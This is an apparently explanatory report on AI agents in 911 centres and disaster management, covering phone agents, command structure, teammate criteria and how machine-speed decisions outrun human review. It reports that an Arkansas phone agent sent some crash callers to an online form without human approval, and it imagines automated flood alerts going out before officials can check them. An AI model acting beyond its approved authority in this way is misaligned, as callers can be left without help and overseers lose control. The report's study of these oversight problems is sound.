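# AI Agents as Teammates in Emergency Response: Accountability, Resilience and Human Control at Machine Speed

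## Emergency command and the AI agents now used in it

An AI agent is software that carries out a task over several steps and can act through other systems, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Emergency services have begun using agents for work that people used to do, so far mostly answering routine phone calls. Researchers have proposed agents that would help run the response to a flood or a hurricane. People who build or study these systems sometimes call them AI teammates, meaning agents with a role in a team whose members depend on their work and must coordinate with them. Researchers disagree about whether the word "teammate" fits.

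Emergency response is an unusual setting for an AI agent because it already has detailed rules about who may give orders to whom. Fire and rescue agencies wrote those rules for people, after incidents in which it was unclear who was in charge. An agent that joins a response needs a place in those rules.

### From the caller to the incident commander

Suppose a woman sees smoke coming from an apartment window and dials 911, the US emergency number. A telecommunicator, the person who answers emergency calls or dispatches responders, asks where she is and what she can see, and types the answers into the computer-aided dispatch system, which tracks open incidents and available crews. The telecommunicator then gives the call a category and a priority, which largely determine how many vehicles go. A call categorised as "smoke in a building" might bring several fire engines and an ambulance, while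 "odd smell" might bring one engine. In a large centre, a colleague then sends the crews by radio, while in a small one the telecommunicator does it with the caller still on the line. Ramos, a police chief, writes in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that this basic sequence has hardly changed since the 1980s.

The crew sets out with roughly the information the telecommunicator wrote down. When the first engine arrives, its officer reports what is visible over the radio and takes command as the incident commander, the person with overall authority over the response. A more senior officer who arrives later may take over after a briefing and a radio announcement, so that everyone knows who is in charge.

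Emergency command in the United States and many other countries follows the Incident Command System. Fire agencies in California developed it after the 1970 wildfires, when crews from different organisations worked side by side with different terminology, radios and chains of command. The federal government made it part of a national standard in 2004.

Its best-known principle is unity of command: every responder reports to exactly one supervisor. A firefighter on the stairs who hears two conflicting orders should never have to work out which officer outranks the other. (Unified command sounds similar and means something else, namely several agencies setting objectives jointly when an incident falls under more than one of them. Each responder still has one supervisor.)

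Span of control is the number of people one supervisor directs. The usual guideline is about five, and the customary range is three to seven. When an incident outgrows that limit, the commander adds a layer of supervisors. The limit exists because a supervisor has limited attention and has to follow the radio, remember where each crew went and notice when one of them has gone quiet.

The command structure grows through delegation. The first officer on the scene takes command and holds every function. As the incident expands, the commander delegates some functions to chiefs for operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration, and keeps the rest. Each chief has authority to act within limits, but the commander remains accountable for the response as a whole. The head of the agency grants the commander's authority, sometimes in a written document that caps spending or rules out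 certain tactics.

All of this assumes that a person fills every position. A commander can ask a planning chief why the forecast was wrong and replace the chief if the answer is poor. An AI agent that talks to a hundred callers at once has no obvious place in a structure that limits a supervisor to about five people.

### Software that transcribes, recommends or acts

Much of what agencies describe as AI does not act on its own. Transcription software turns the caller's words into text and may also translate them. Recommending software suggests that the call is probably a building fire, or proposes the nearest engines, and the telecommunicator accepts or ignores the suggestion. An agent can transfer the caller, give her an instruction or end the conversation by itself. A practical test of whether a centre has bought an agent is whether the software can still do something to the caller when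 the telecommunicator does nothing.

Official descriptions do not always keep to this line. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an infographic from the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, presents AI as a decision-support tool for staff. A fact sheet from NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, uses the same phrase but also credits AI with "automating initial detection and triage". Triage means deciding who gets help first, so if software does this before a person looks at the call, "decision support" understates its role. Software that only analyses calls can also be controversial. Seattle's fire department ran such software on medical 911 calls for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

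A second set of terms, familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons, describes how much control a person has over the system's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect. The same dispatch software could run in any of these ways. It might propose Engine 4 and wait for the telecommunicator to press a key, send Engine 4 after ten seconds unless the telecommunicator cancels, or send it without waiting. One agent can also have different settings for different actions. For example, it might answer questions about opening hours unsupervised but need approval to open an incident.

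### Agents on the non-emergency line

It is hard to say how many centres run agents that act. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported for the trade outlet EMS1 in December 2026 that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 respondents, all emergency communications professionals, said that AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff. The 42% combines centres that have relied on a system for a year with centres still comparing products. It also refers to centres although the respondents were individuals, so several people from one large centre could have skewed the result unless the analysis corrected for this. And unless the respondents were a random sample from the country's centres, the figure can't be generalised beyond the people who answered.

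Other estimates are both lower and higher. In *AI in Public Safety* (2026), published by the vendor PowerDMS, 22.8% of 1,975 staff said they had used AI to support operations, but the sample combined emergency communications staff with police, prison, fire and ambulance staff. Intrado (2026), which sells 911 technology, reports that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI. None of the three figures separates agents from transcription and other uses of AI.

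Where agents do act, they seem to have started on the non-emergency line, which takes noise complaints, reports of stolen bicycles and questions about permits. The Salt Lake Valley centre in Utah takes about 1.1 million calls a year, 600,000 of them non-emergency, and FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley* reported that 24 of the state's 28 centres already used AI on that line. In Norfolk, Virginia, the city's 911 manager told WTKR that an agent was handling more than 40% of non-emergency calls. He expected this to speed up emergency response, but *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls* notes that he gave no data showing it had.

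San Diego County offers the most detailed account of how such a system goes live. The sheriff's office receives 1,200 to 1,800 non-emergency calls a day, and the people who answer them also answer 911. Callers could wait 20 minutes before learning that they had the wrong number. Police1 reports that in March 2026 the office launched a voice agent called Hyper on the non-emergency line. Hyper does not answer 911 calls. It offers callers Spanish, asks what they need and asks follow-up questions. It then answers them, texts them a link or transfers them to the courts, the city police or, if the matter sounds like an emergency, the 911 queue. Callers can also ask for a human operator.

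Before the launch, the office spent six months on testing, which took much of one full-time employee's time. The team gave the system tens of thousands of recorded calls so that it could handle local place names and dialects, and tried to confuse it. Then they let it take live calls for five minutes at a time, then ten minutes, then a few hours, while staff watched and could intervene, which is the plain sense of having a human on the loop. Once Hyper had handled the twelve busiest hours of the day, the office switched it on around the clock. Staff still monitor and correct it, but at nearly 2,000 calls a day they presumably supervise its overall performance and join most calls only if Hyper transfers them. Calls it cannot place go to the 911 operators.

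Captain Nathan Rowley, who runs the centre, says waiting times on the non-emergency line have fallen by half and 911 calls get answered sooner. These are the office's own early figures, and it was still collecting data. The office was also setting up a ten-person remote unit to take non-emergency calls in the same period, so the software may not account for all of the improvement.

Some dispatchers in San Diego worried that they needed permission from Hyper, the phone agent, to send a deputy. They did not, and Rowley concedes that the office should have explained Hyper better to its own staff. Dispatchers are trained to know exactly whose orders they follow, but without anyone intending it, some had come to think that the agent might have authority over them.

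In Craighead County, Arkansas, an agent nicknamed Lezle took close to 5,000 non-emergency calls in about two months and handled over half of them without a dispatcher, according to Taylor, in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, which retells a report by the local station K8 News. Early on, Lezle told some people reporting car crashes to file an accident report online, although the county sends an officer to every crash. The agent transfers a call to a human when the caller says "emergency", "breathing" or "fire", but a person describing a collision may well use none of those words. Dispatchers report such errors to their administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmer.

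The case is a second-hand report of an early fault, and it mentions no injury. But it is hard to reconcile with a common industry reassurance. Intrado, for example, maintains that a person must explicitly authorise every real-world decision an AI system makes, including sending out crews and closing an incident. Lezle sent a crash caller to a web form instead of dispatching an officer, which was in effect a decision that no officer would come, and no person had approved it.

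An error like this also shows why responsibility, accountability and legal liability need to be distinguished, though people use the words interchangeably. Responsibility belongs to whoever had the task of getting the outcome right and can fairly be blamed or credited for it. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Legal liability means being subject to an order to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and the law can impose it on a person or organisation that did nothing blameworthy. If a crash victim had come to harm while filling in the form, a programmer might have been partly responsible, and the centre's director would have had to account for the harm to the county. A court might have found the county liable, or it might have found no one liable, since US law often shields public bodies from such claims.

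### Few staff, many products

Staffing problems explain much of the pressure to adopt AI agents. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports a survey of 1,379 people working in emergency communications centres, in which 74% reported open positions and 58% reported difficulty hiring. Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers* cites an industry estimate that annual turnover among dispatchers can run from 15% to over 30%. Burnout has since overtaken vacancies as the main worry in an annual survey, according to NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025). NENA, a professional association, runs that survey with Carbyne, which sells call-handling systems to the same centres, so its framing may favour problems that technology can fix.

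The offices that plan for disasters and coordinate the response are even more thinly staffed. Greenberg and Anderson (2026), in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, written for the policy programme Aspen Digital, cite research by Argonne National Laboratory which found that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or none. Nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. These figures do not cover 911 centres. Meanwhile, the number of US weather and climate disasters costing at least a billion dollars rose from an average of 6.7 a year in 2000–2009 to 23 a year in 2020–2024.

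Greenberg and Anderson base their account of the work on workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 organisations, held between December 2025 and March 2026. The sample is small and not random, but it gives specific detail about how participants spend their time. The emergency managers most often named situational awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and where, as their hardest task. "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026," said one county official. Several already use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to take notes, translate and draft incident action plans. Some use personal accounts their employer has not approved, and say they enter only public information.

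An office with one employee has a strong reason to buy an agent and very little capacity to supervise it. San Diego's six months of testing would have taken up much of that employee's time.

Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) searched the market between October 2025 and March 2026 for *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a study by the research organisation RAND. They identified 1,179 AI products from 717 companies with some potential use in emergency management. Of these, 53% serve the response phase, 36% recovery and 12% preparedness. More than 40% are general-purpose tools not designed specifically for emergencies. Most products cover only a small part of a task, so an agency would need to combine several. Jensen and colleagues also found that most do nothing to help organisations coordinate with one another, which is a large part of emergency managers' work.

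Some of the RAND study's findings matter especially in a disaster. One product in five needs another product to work. Most require continuous internet access, which a storm can cut off, and 68% of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help. The team worked almost entirely from public information, much of it gathered with language models. They did not observe which products agencies use or how well they perform, so the study covers only what is on the market. The Markle foundation paid for the study and launched the initiative behind the Aspen Digital report, with the stated aim of spreading responsible adoption, although both documents openly describe the obstacles.

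### A proposed coordinator for many agents

In *Disaster Management in the Era of Agentic AI Systems*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose Disaster Copilot, a system meant to address the narrowness of existing tools. They call it a "vision", and it has not been deployed. They observe that a model that forecasts flooding and a model that predicts traffic may each work well but use different formats, map scales and update times. An emergency manager who wants to know which evacuation routes will stay dry then has to reconcile the two by hand, under time pressure.

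In their design, each specialised "sub-agent" handles one domain: early warning, risk prediction, situational awareness, resource allocation, or damage assessment and recovery. The sub-agents draw on satellite images, weather radar, ground sensors and social media. Software called an orchestrator coordinates them, passes the output of one to another and assembles the results on a dashboard that all the agencies share. To answer the evacuation question, it would feed the flood forecast into the road model and show the manager the remaining routes. Li and colleagues want the orchestrator to run on local devices where connections are poor, and to store lessons from past disasters so that an agency does not lose them when experienced staff leave. Emergency managers in the Aspen Digital workshops complained of losing knowledge in this way.

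The literature that Li and colleagues review mostly concerns single models on single tasks, such as mapping floods from radar images or finding victims from drones. Good results on these tasks suggest that each model could work, but they are weak evidence that a coordinator could combine the models reliably during a hurricane, when several data feeds may be late or wrong at once.

The design also raises a question about command, even if people keep every formal decision. Li and colleagues intend the orchestrator to filter and rank incoming updates so that responders can concentrate on the most important decisions. In the Incident Command System, the planning chief collects and sorts information, and the commander can ask what they left out and why. An orchestrator would do this sorting continuously and for several agencies at once. If it ranked a report of a failing levee too low, the commander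 might never know to ask about it.

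## What makes an AI agent a teammate

Dependence alone can't make something a teammate. A commander who used Disaster Copilot would depend on its orchestrator much as commanders now depend on a planning chief, but the same commander also depends on the radio. Researchers who study teams have identified the other conditions, most of them before today's AI agents existed.

The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written mainly with military uses in mind, holds that an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the other members. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) sets more demanding conditions. It starts from how people coordinate with one another and considers how far software could do the same. Together, the two give five conditions: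 interdependence, shared goals, common ground, predictability and readiness to be redirected.

### The five conditions

Team members are interdependent when the result of each one's work depends on what the others do. In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the same report, the committee points out that an infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but none of these is a team member. The committee also excludes people who each report separately to an officer and receive separate orders. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues likewise make interdependence central to designing machines that work less like tools and more like teammates.

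Shared goals are part of what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together. It commits each member to put the team's longer-term goals ahead of their own short-term ones, and to warn the others before dropping out. An engine crew keeps the compact when it parks past the front door to leave room for the ladder truck. It is less clear what sharing a goal means for software. The National Academies committee conceded that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear", a remark that *'Human-AI Teaming' – Review of the National Academies of Science Report* repeats. If a vendor tuned a phone agent to finish calls without transferring them, the agent would serve the centre's goals on most calls but work against them on a few.

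Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that members share and use to make sense of each other's messages. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander called one of his staff to make sure he had noticed it, because the display could not show who had seen what. Saying "roger that" over the radio solves the same problem with little effort. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) includes a paramedic's account of a call on which common ground failed. He was with a critical patient in a remote area and wanted a helicopter, but he could reach the paramedic who was on her way to him only through a third person. She had not seen the patient, and she said not to launch the helicopter.

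Teammates have to be predictable to each other, since people can plan their own actions only if they know roughly what the others will do. Skilled teams learn this from long experience together, while organisations with high turnover, including many 911 centres, rely on written procedures. Klein and colleagues note that designers face a trade-off, because the more an agent adapts to its user, the harder it may become for that user to predict.

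Finally, team members must be able to redirect one another as conditions change. A supervisor must be able to set or tighten limits on an agent during an incident, without waiting for a programmer to change the code. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) treats this as one of two basic requirements. The other is that people can see what the agent is doing and will do next.

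In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compact, though they expected that agents might eventually join teams the way a young child or a novice can. In 2022 the National Academies committee found that AI was still well short of that standard. Language models have since become far better at following ordinary speech, which removes part of the difficulty. But a fluent agent can still fail to warn anyone that a task is beyond its ability. Lezle, the Arkansas phone agent, apparently gave dispatchers no sign that it might be misjudging crash calls.

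### Four systems tested

A transcriber fails the first condition, so it is a tool, even if the centre would struggle without it. The telecommunicator may depend on its text, and a wrong street name could send a crew to the wrong place, but the transcriber does the same thing no matter how she uses the text.

A triage recommender comes closer to being a teammate. The telecommunicator makes the final decision on its suggestions, so the two depend on each other to a degree and she can easily redirect the outcome. But the recommender usually lacks common ground with her. It may receive no signal that she has heard a child coughing in the background or that she has read its suggestion, so "adviser" seems about the right term for it.

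A dispatching agent that sends Engine 4 unless someone cancels is much closer to being a teammate. The crew, the telecommunicator and the incident commander all act on its choices, and it needs current information from them to choose well. Suppose the captain of Engine 4 reports a broken pump over the radio. If the agent doesn't receive radio traffic, it will keep assigning an engine that can't pump water, and the telecommunicator will have to watch for this on top of her other work. People can redirect the agent only if they have enough time to read its proposal and think about it before the chance to cancel ends.

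A drone swarm is several aircraft that divide up a search area among themselves. They coordinate closely, but mostly with one another, so they could be a separate team that happens to work near people. A commander cannot direct twenty aircraft one by one, so to be a teammate, the swarm would have to act as a single member. It would need to accept an order to leave a valley, keep to airspace that a helicopter pilot can plan around, and report which ground it has left unsearched after losing a drone. A swarm that flies well but only sends back video meets none of these conditions.

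In each case, whether the agent is a teammate depends as much on the installation as on the software. An agency can't tell from a product description whether it is buying a teammate, because that is largely determined by the agency's own radio links, approval settings and staff training.

### Person and machine as one unit

Researchers can also study such systems without deciding whether the machine is a teammate. In their 1983 article "Cognitive Systems Engineering: New Wine in New Bottles", Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed treating a person and a machine as a joint cognitive system, meaning one unit that perceives, decides and solves problems. The purpose is to test the two together, because separate tests would miss problems in how they work as a pair. Even if a recommender and a telecommunicator are each usually right, they could do worse together than either would alone, for example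 if the telecommunicator stops asking her own follow-up questions once a suggestion appears.

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, published in Domestic Preparedness, Kates and Martuscello apply the idea to emergency management. Kates plans business continuity for a convenience store chain, and Martuscello directs emergency management for Nashua, New Hampshire. In their scheme, agents process large amounts of data quickly, while emergency managers check the agents' predictions against reports from the ground, refine the evacuation plan and keep the public message consistent. They contrast this with an imagined flood in which automated warnings reach residents before officials have issued any of their own.

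They advise breaking existing work into its component tasks, deciding which of these suit automation, and retraining staff for the roles that remain. They also want staff to learn how the system can fail and to stay able to do its tasks by hand. They mention the Next Generation Fire System, which NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, uses to detect fires from satellite data and alert forecasters and land managers. Taking the joint view would mean measuring the time from the first sign of heat to a crew setting out, as well as how many fires the software finds.

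This seems a sensible way to design a control room, although Kates and Martuscello argue for it without reporting a trial. It also leaves a gap in accountability, because an inquiry can learn a great deal from studying the telecommunicator and her software as one unit but can't discipline that unit.

### Whether the word shifts blame

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues against the teammate metaphor. In the passage that the National Academies committee quotes, he asks whether designers can build systems that match this image or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances", which make it clearer that the system serves people's goals and people remain in control.

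A related objection is that calling an AI agent a teammate encourages people to treat it as one more party that might be at fault, even though it can't answer for its conduct as a teammate can. Some of the blame then moves away from the people who bought, configured or supervised the agent.

The first premise is true of human teammates, who can explain themselves, accept blame and lose their jobs. The committee denies that the word "teammate" implies this. It notes that armed forces have long worked with animals, and that people, search dogs and drones had interdependent roles in the response to the 2021 collapse of a condominium building in Surfside, Florida. No one expects a dog to search as a person would, or to explain its actions afterwards. On this view, "team" describes how the work fits together, and the committee explicitly rejects the assumption that team members must have equal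 responsibility or authority.

The second premise is much harder to deny. An agent can generate an explanation of what it did, and the explanation may be accurate, but no sanction affects the agent the way losing a job affects a person. Nelson Lim, in RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), states that AI is not a moral agent. Yet he keeps the word "teammate", and asks organisations to make one human owner, "not a committee", accountable for each system's performance and failures.

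The remaining claim is that the word "teammate" itself shifts blame. Neither Lim's commentary nor the committee's chapter offers evidence for or against this claim about how people behave, but it is at least plausible. The confusion among San Diego's dispatchers showed that staff can easily misjudge a phone agent's authority, whatever it is called. But ambulance workers interviewed by Hou and colleagues worried about being blamed themselves. One said that if the AI chose the wrong protocol, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it."

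The committee's reply works as a point about meaning, since a researcher can call an agent a teammate without suggesting that it could be guilty of anything. The reply works less well in a dispatch centre, where few people will have read the definition and the ordinary sense of "teammate" includes loyalty and shared blame. A search dog also has a handler everyone can identify. An agency that wants to use the word could reasonably follow Lim and put a person's name next to the agent's. It would lose little by calling the agent "the phone system" in its written orders.

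### What ambulance crews want from AI

Most of this debate has been among researchers, but Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians across the United States in June and July 2025. Sixteen were basic or advanced emergency medical technicians, and nine were paramedics, who have more training. Two of the paramedics were emergency medical chiefs in one of the country's largest fire departments. The 25 clinicians worked for municipal, private and volunteer services and had between one and 35 years of experience, although the twelve basic-level technicians averaged under two and a half years.

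Each interview lasted 22 to 63 minutes and covered a whole call, from dispatch to the hospital and the paperwork afterwards. Two researchers coded the transcripts and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.89). No new themes appeared after the twentieth interview. The lead researcher had worked in emergency medical services, which probably helped with the questions but may also have influenced the interpretation of the answers.

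The clinicians described work that already depends heavily on unspoken coordination. Regular partners develop non-verbal signals, and new ones agree early in the shift on how they like to work. Under stress they fall back on protocols everyone has learned. Information from dispatch is often wrong by the time it arrives, and 19 of the 25 compared the process to a game of telephone or described something similar. One had walked into calls for abdominal pain and found a patient in cardiac arrest.

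Hou and colleagues group the clinicians' worries about AI into five tensions:

- **Law and privacy.** Thirteen were unsure how AI would handle patient data under privacy law, and nine raised liability.
- **Technical integrity.** Nineteen worried about accuracy, including invented answers. Ten pointed out that bad data entry would produce bad advice, and seven feared losing the connection in the field.
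- **Human judgement.** Thirteen said software lacks the empathy and sense of a scene that the job needs, such as noticing a patient's manner or feeling that a room is unsafe.
- **Autonomy and expertise.** Eleven feared losing control over clinical decisions. One paramedic said crews would become "bodies that move other bodies around".
- **Workflow friction.** Fifteen thought AI could add to their mental load or pull their attention away at a bad moment.

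These numbers show what came up in conversation with 25 people, not how common each worry is across the profession.

The study offers five design principles to address the tensions. AI should support thinking that is spread across the crew, for instance by displaying vital signs where everyone can see them, and should leave radio, phone and vehicle computer as separate channels. It should help crews notice, understand and anticipate what is happening, by speaking aloud so that eyes stay on the patient and by showing the findings behind a suspected diagnosis. It should act as a consultant whom clinicians can overrule, and give less guidance as they gain experience. It should adjust to the severity of the call, collecting data without asking questions during a cardiac arrest but perhaps offering suggestions on a minor call. Its core functions should work without a connection, with accuracy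 above 99.9% for drug doses, a threshold that Hou and colleagues don't derive from data.

They conclude that sometimes the most human-centred AI is one that "stays in the background". In support of the fourth principle, they write that clinicians rarely imagined AI during assessment and treatment on the scene. But in their own table, ten of the eleven uses that clinicians suggested, including dose calculation and help with diagnosis, apply to those stages. Clinicians seldom suggested AI for arriving at the scene or for first contact with the patient. The advice that AI should go silent during a cardiac arrest therefore looks more like the researchers' judgement than the clinicians' request. It may still be right, particularly since the interviewers had asked people to imagine AI that was 100% accurate, and a real system would interrupt them with some wrong advice.

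Staying in the background is also hard to reconcile with the conditions for a teammate. Klein and colleagues reject the advice to build automation that people barely notice. In their example, an aircraft has ice on one wing, and the automation compensates for the uneven lift without alerting the crew. When it reaches its limit, it returns control to a crew that isn't ready to fly the plane.

The two positions are compatible if "background" means that the system demands little attention, not that its actions are hidden. A tool that records the time of each injection can run silently. One that adjusts a ventilator should make each change visible and alert the crew well before it reaches the limit of what it can adjust. The recording tool does not qualify as a teammate under the five conditions, but it may be what the crew needs during a cardiac arrest.

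### Which kinds of team researchers have studied

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 papers, containing 54 studies, that used the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. They classified each team by how its members depend on one another, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads and how information flows. Five types covered 42 of the 54 studies.

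| Type of team | Studies | Members | How they work | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | The AI advises, then the person decides | One designated leader |
| Ad hoc Dependency | 11 | Three or more | All work together in different roles | Shared |
| Ad hoc Forced Dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | Back and forth, because neither can finish alone | One designated leader |
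| Paired Equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | Back and forth in the same role | Shared |
| Group Equanimity | 3 | Three or more | All work together in the same role | Shared |

The triage recommender is an AI Assistant. Hughes and Habli doubt that AI Assistants are more than tools, since the person could do the whole task alone and always makes the final decision. In two other types, people and AI have the same role and so bring no distinct abilities. Excluding all three types would remove 25 of the field's 54 studies.

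Ad hoc Forced Dependency fits a rescuer working with a search drone. In one study of this type, an AI flew a drone over a simulated combat zone to look for hostages, and a person, who could take over the controls, carried out the rescue. Ad hoc Dependency, in which several members with different roles form a team for one event, most resembles disaster response. In one study of this type, people and AI handled police, fire and hazardous-materials resources in a simulated emergency.

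Only five of the papers dealt with disaster response. Two fell under Ad hoc Dependency, one under Ad hoc Forced Dependency, one under AI Assistant, and one fitted none of the five types. All five papers used simulations or games, including one set in *Minecraft*.

Even in the type closest to real emergency command, members share the leadership, which unity of command rules out. According to the paper's classifications, only two of the 54 studies looked at a team with a designated leader and more than two members. In one, a person taught five drones how to move, and the other was set in a supermarket. Both teams had only one human. None of the 54 studies looked at a team led from outside, as an incident commander leads a search crew.

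Hughes and Habli also found no team with what they call pooled interdependence, in which members contribute to a result without interacting. A phone agent and human call-takers work in roughly this way when they share a non-emergency line, until the agent transfers a call, and this is the arrangement in which emergency services have begun to use agents. The review covered only papers from before April 2025, and its search would have missed work on "human-autonomy teams" or "human-agent teams", so relevant experiments may exist under other names. But Hughes and Habli warn that findings from one type of team are unlikely to carry over to a very different one. Some of these studies measured how two players scored goals in a car-football game, and an incident commander can learn very little from such results.

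## How machine-speed decisions outrun human control

People tend to say that an agent works at "machine speed" when a commander no longer has time to redirect it. The phrase covers several different problems, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

### Four problems with one name

A single action may take effect too fast for anyone to stop it. Dispatch software that sends a fire engine unless someone cancels within ten seconds is a mild case, and a train's automatic brake is an extreme one.

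In other cases no single action is especially fast, but there are too many recommendations for anyone to review them all. If an agent proposes one welfare check a minute during a heatwave, staff may have time to review any one of them but not the whole list. Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026) reports that a panel at a security academy in Abu Dhabi opened with the question of what a command centre should do when its AI produces alerts faster than the staff can process them.

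Agents can also react to one another. In United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, Tshilidzi Marwala imagines a model in an armed conflict that estimates a 70% chance of enemy attack and triggers a defensive posture. The enemy's model classifies the posture as preparation for an attack and responds, which seems to confirm the original forecast. In a civil emergency, a routing agent might send evacuees down one road and a traffic agent might divert them because of congestion. If the routing agent then treats the diversion as a sign of flooding, it will close a dry road. A person watching only one agent would see nothing wrong.

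The last problem is that some effects are irreversible, which determines how long a review can take before it becomes pointless. Slow human decisions can be irreversible too, so this problem is not specific to machine speed.

A ten-second delay before each action gives people a chance to stop a single mistake, but with hundreds of actions an hour, they would mostly be watching countdowns. Extra reviewers can clear a backlog, but they can't act fast enough when a train has to brake immediately. Marwala recommends deliberate friction, including limits on how quickly models may update themselves without human oversight. That could stop two agents from continually reacting to each other's outputs, but in an earthquake warning system, the same friction would use up the warning time.

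### The time available for one decision

The decision window is the time between the first sign that someone must decide and the moment after which nobody can undo the effect. The effect may come from an action, such as a mistaken evacuation order, or from doing nothing while a train runs onto damaged track. A person controls the outcome in the moment only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < decision window.

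In an emergency, a decision has to come early enough for the order to take effect. A train on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, takes about 20 seconds to slow from 70 to 27 miles an hour, according to the operator's *Earthquake Safety*. If sensors detect an earthquake 25 seconds before strong shaking reaches the track, that leaves five seconds to decide and to start braking. BART says its sensors used to ring a bell in the control centre, and supervisors then decided whether to radio the drivers and tell them to brake.

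Longer windows can be enough if people have prepared well. At the Abu Dhabi panel, Saif Al Dhaheri, director of the national operations centre at the United Arab Emirates' emergency authority, said his teams often had just 90 seconds to act on missile and drone threats. People still made the decision. He was describing his own organisation, and the Khaleej Times report gives no figures on how well his teams did, but the claim is believable. Ninety seconds would be too short for an emergency manager who had to open a laptop first, but his staff were already watching for the threat, so they noticed it almost immediately, and they presumably knew their options in advance.

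### The time available for many decisions

Enough time for each decision doesn't guarantee enough for all of them. Let λ be the number of recommendations an hour, s the hours a proper review takes, and c the number of reviewers. The workload is then

u = λs/c,

which is the share of the reviewers' time that the work would fill. It must stay below 1.

Suppose an agent makes 60 recommendations an hour and a proper review takes 90 seconds. One reviewer would need 1.5 hours to review each hour's recommendations. She can review 40 an hour properly and leave a third unreviewed, or she can spend 60 seconds on each and review none properly. If she insists on reviewing every one in full, the backlog grows by 20 an hour.

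San Diego's phone agent takes up to 1,800 calls a day, or 75 an hour on average. If checking a call took 90 seconds, each hour's calls would take almost 1.9 hours to check, so two people working around the clock would barely keep up.

Keeping u just below 1 isn't enough either, because recommendations arrive unevenly and a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up. In the simplest queueing model, M/M/1, the mean wait before a review begins is u/(μ − λ), where μ, the number of reviews one person can finish in an hour, is 40.

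| Recommendations an hour | Workload of one reviewer | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.5 minutes |
| 30 | 0.75 | 4.5 minutes |
| 36 | 0.90 | 13.5 minutes |
| 38 | 0.95 | 28.5 minutes |
| 60 | 1.50 | Grows without limit |

At 36 recommendations an hour, the reviewer is idle a tenth of the time, yet the average recommendation still waits 13.5 minutes, which reduces the time left for the decision. If reviews had to start within ten minutes to be useful, about 46% of recommendations would miss the deadline, even though the reviewer never makes a mistake and never falls permanently behind. Two reviewers sharing one queue could handle all 60 recommendations an hour with a mean wait of about two minutes.

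The model assumes that recommendations arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that the reviewer takes recommendations in order of arrival and never tires or takes a break, that nobody drops a recommendation from the queue, and that the queue has had time to settle. Some of these assumptions make the wait look too long. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the mean wait at 36 recommendations an hour would halve, and in the first hour of an incident the queue would still be building up. Reviewing urgent recommendations first would also shorten their wait, but the others would wait longer. In a real storm, however, recommendations would arrive in bursts, when a levee fails or a power line comes down, and that makes waits longer. The figures are useful for seeing how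 sharply delay rises near full workload, but not for setting an agency's staffing.

### A flood before the officials have met

Kates and Martuscello, writing in Domestic Preparedness, imagine a flood that involves one decision, so workload isn't the difficulty. On a stormy evening in a small suburb, a forecasting system detects heavier rain and within minutes predicts which streets will flood. It sends residents an alert with maps and estimated times. A navigation platform linked to the forecast starts offering evacuation routes and changes them as users report hazards. The emergency managers are still convening when they realise people have already left. They then have to check the routes and align their own messages during the evacuation.

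The outcome depends on how long the water takes to arrive, which Kates and Martuscello don't say. Suppose the first street floods 40 minutes after the forecast and residents need 25 minutes to get out. The officials then have 15 minutes to notice the forecast, understand it, agree and issue a warning. If they take 20 minutes to gather, only the automated alert could have reached residents in time. If the water takes three hours, the automated alert gained little and deprived the officials of the chance to check the routes.

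Kates and Martuscello want emergency managers to check such predictions, which is good advice for the three-hour flood. In the 40-minute flood, an agent that waited for validation would warn people too late. They also don't say who runs the forecasting system and the navigation platform. If private companies run them, the officials could meet within a minute and still be unable to stop the routes from going out.

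Kates and Martuscello offer the scenario as an illustration. Earthquake warning systems provide better evidence of what happens when warnings go out before anyone has met, because they have worked that way for years.

### Trains that stop without asking anyone

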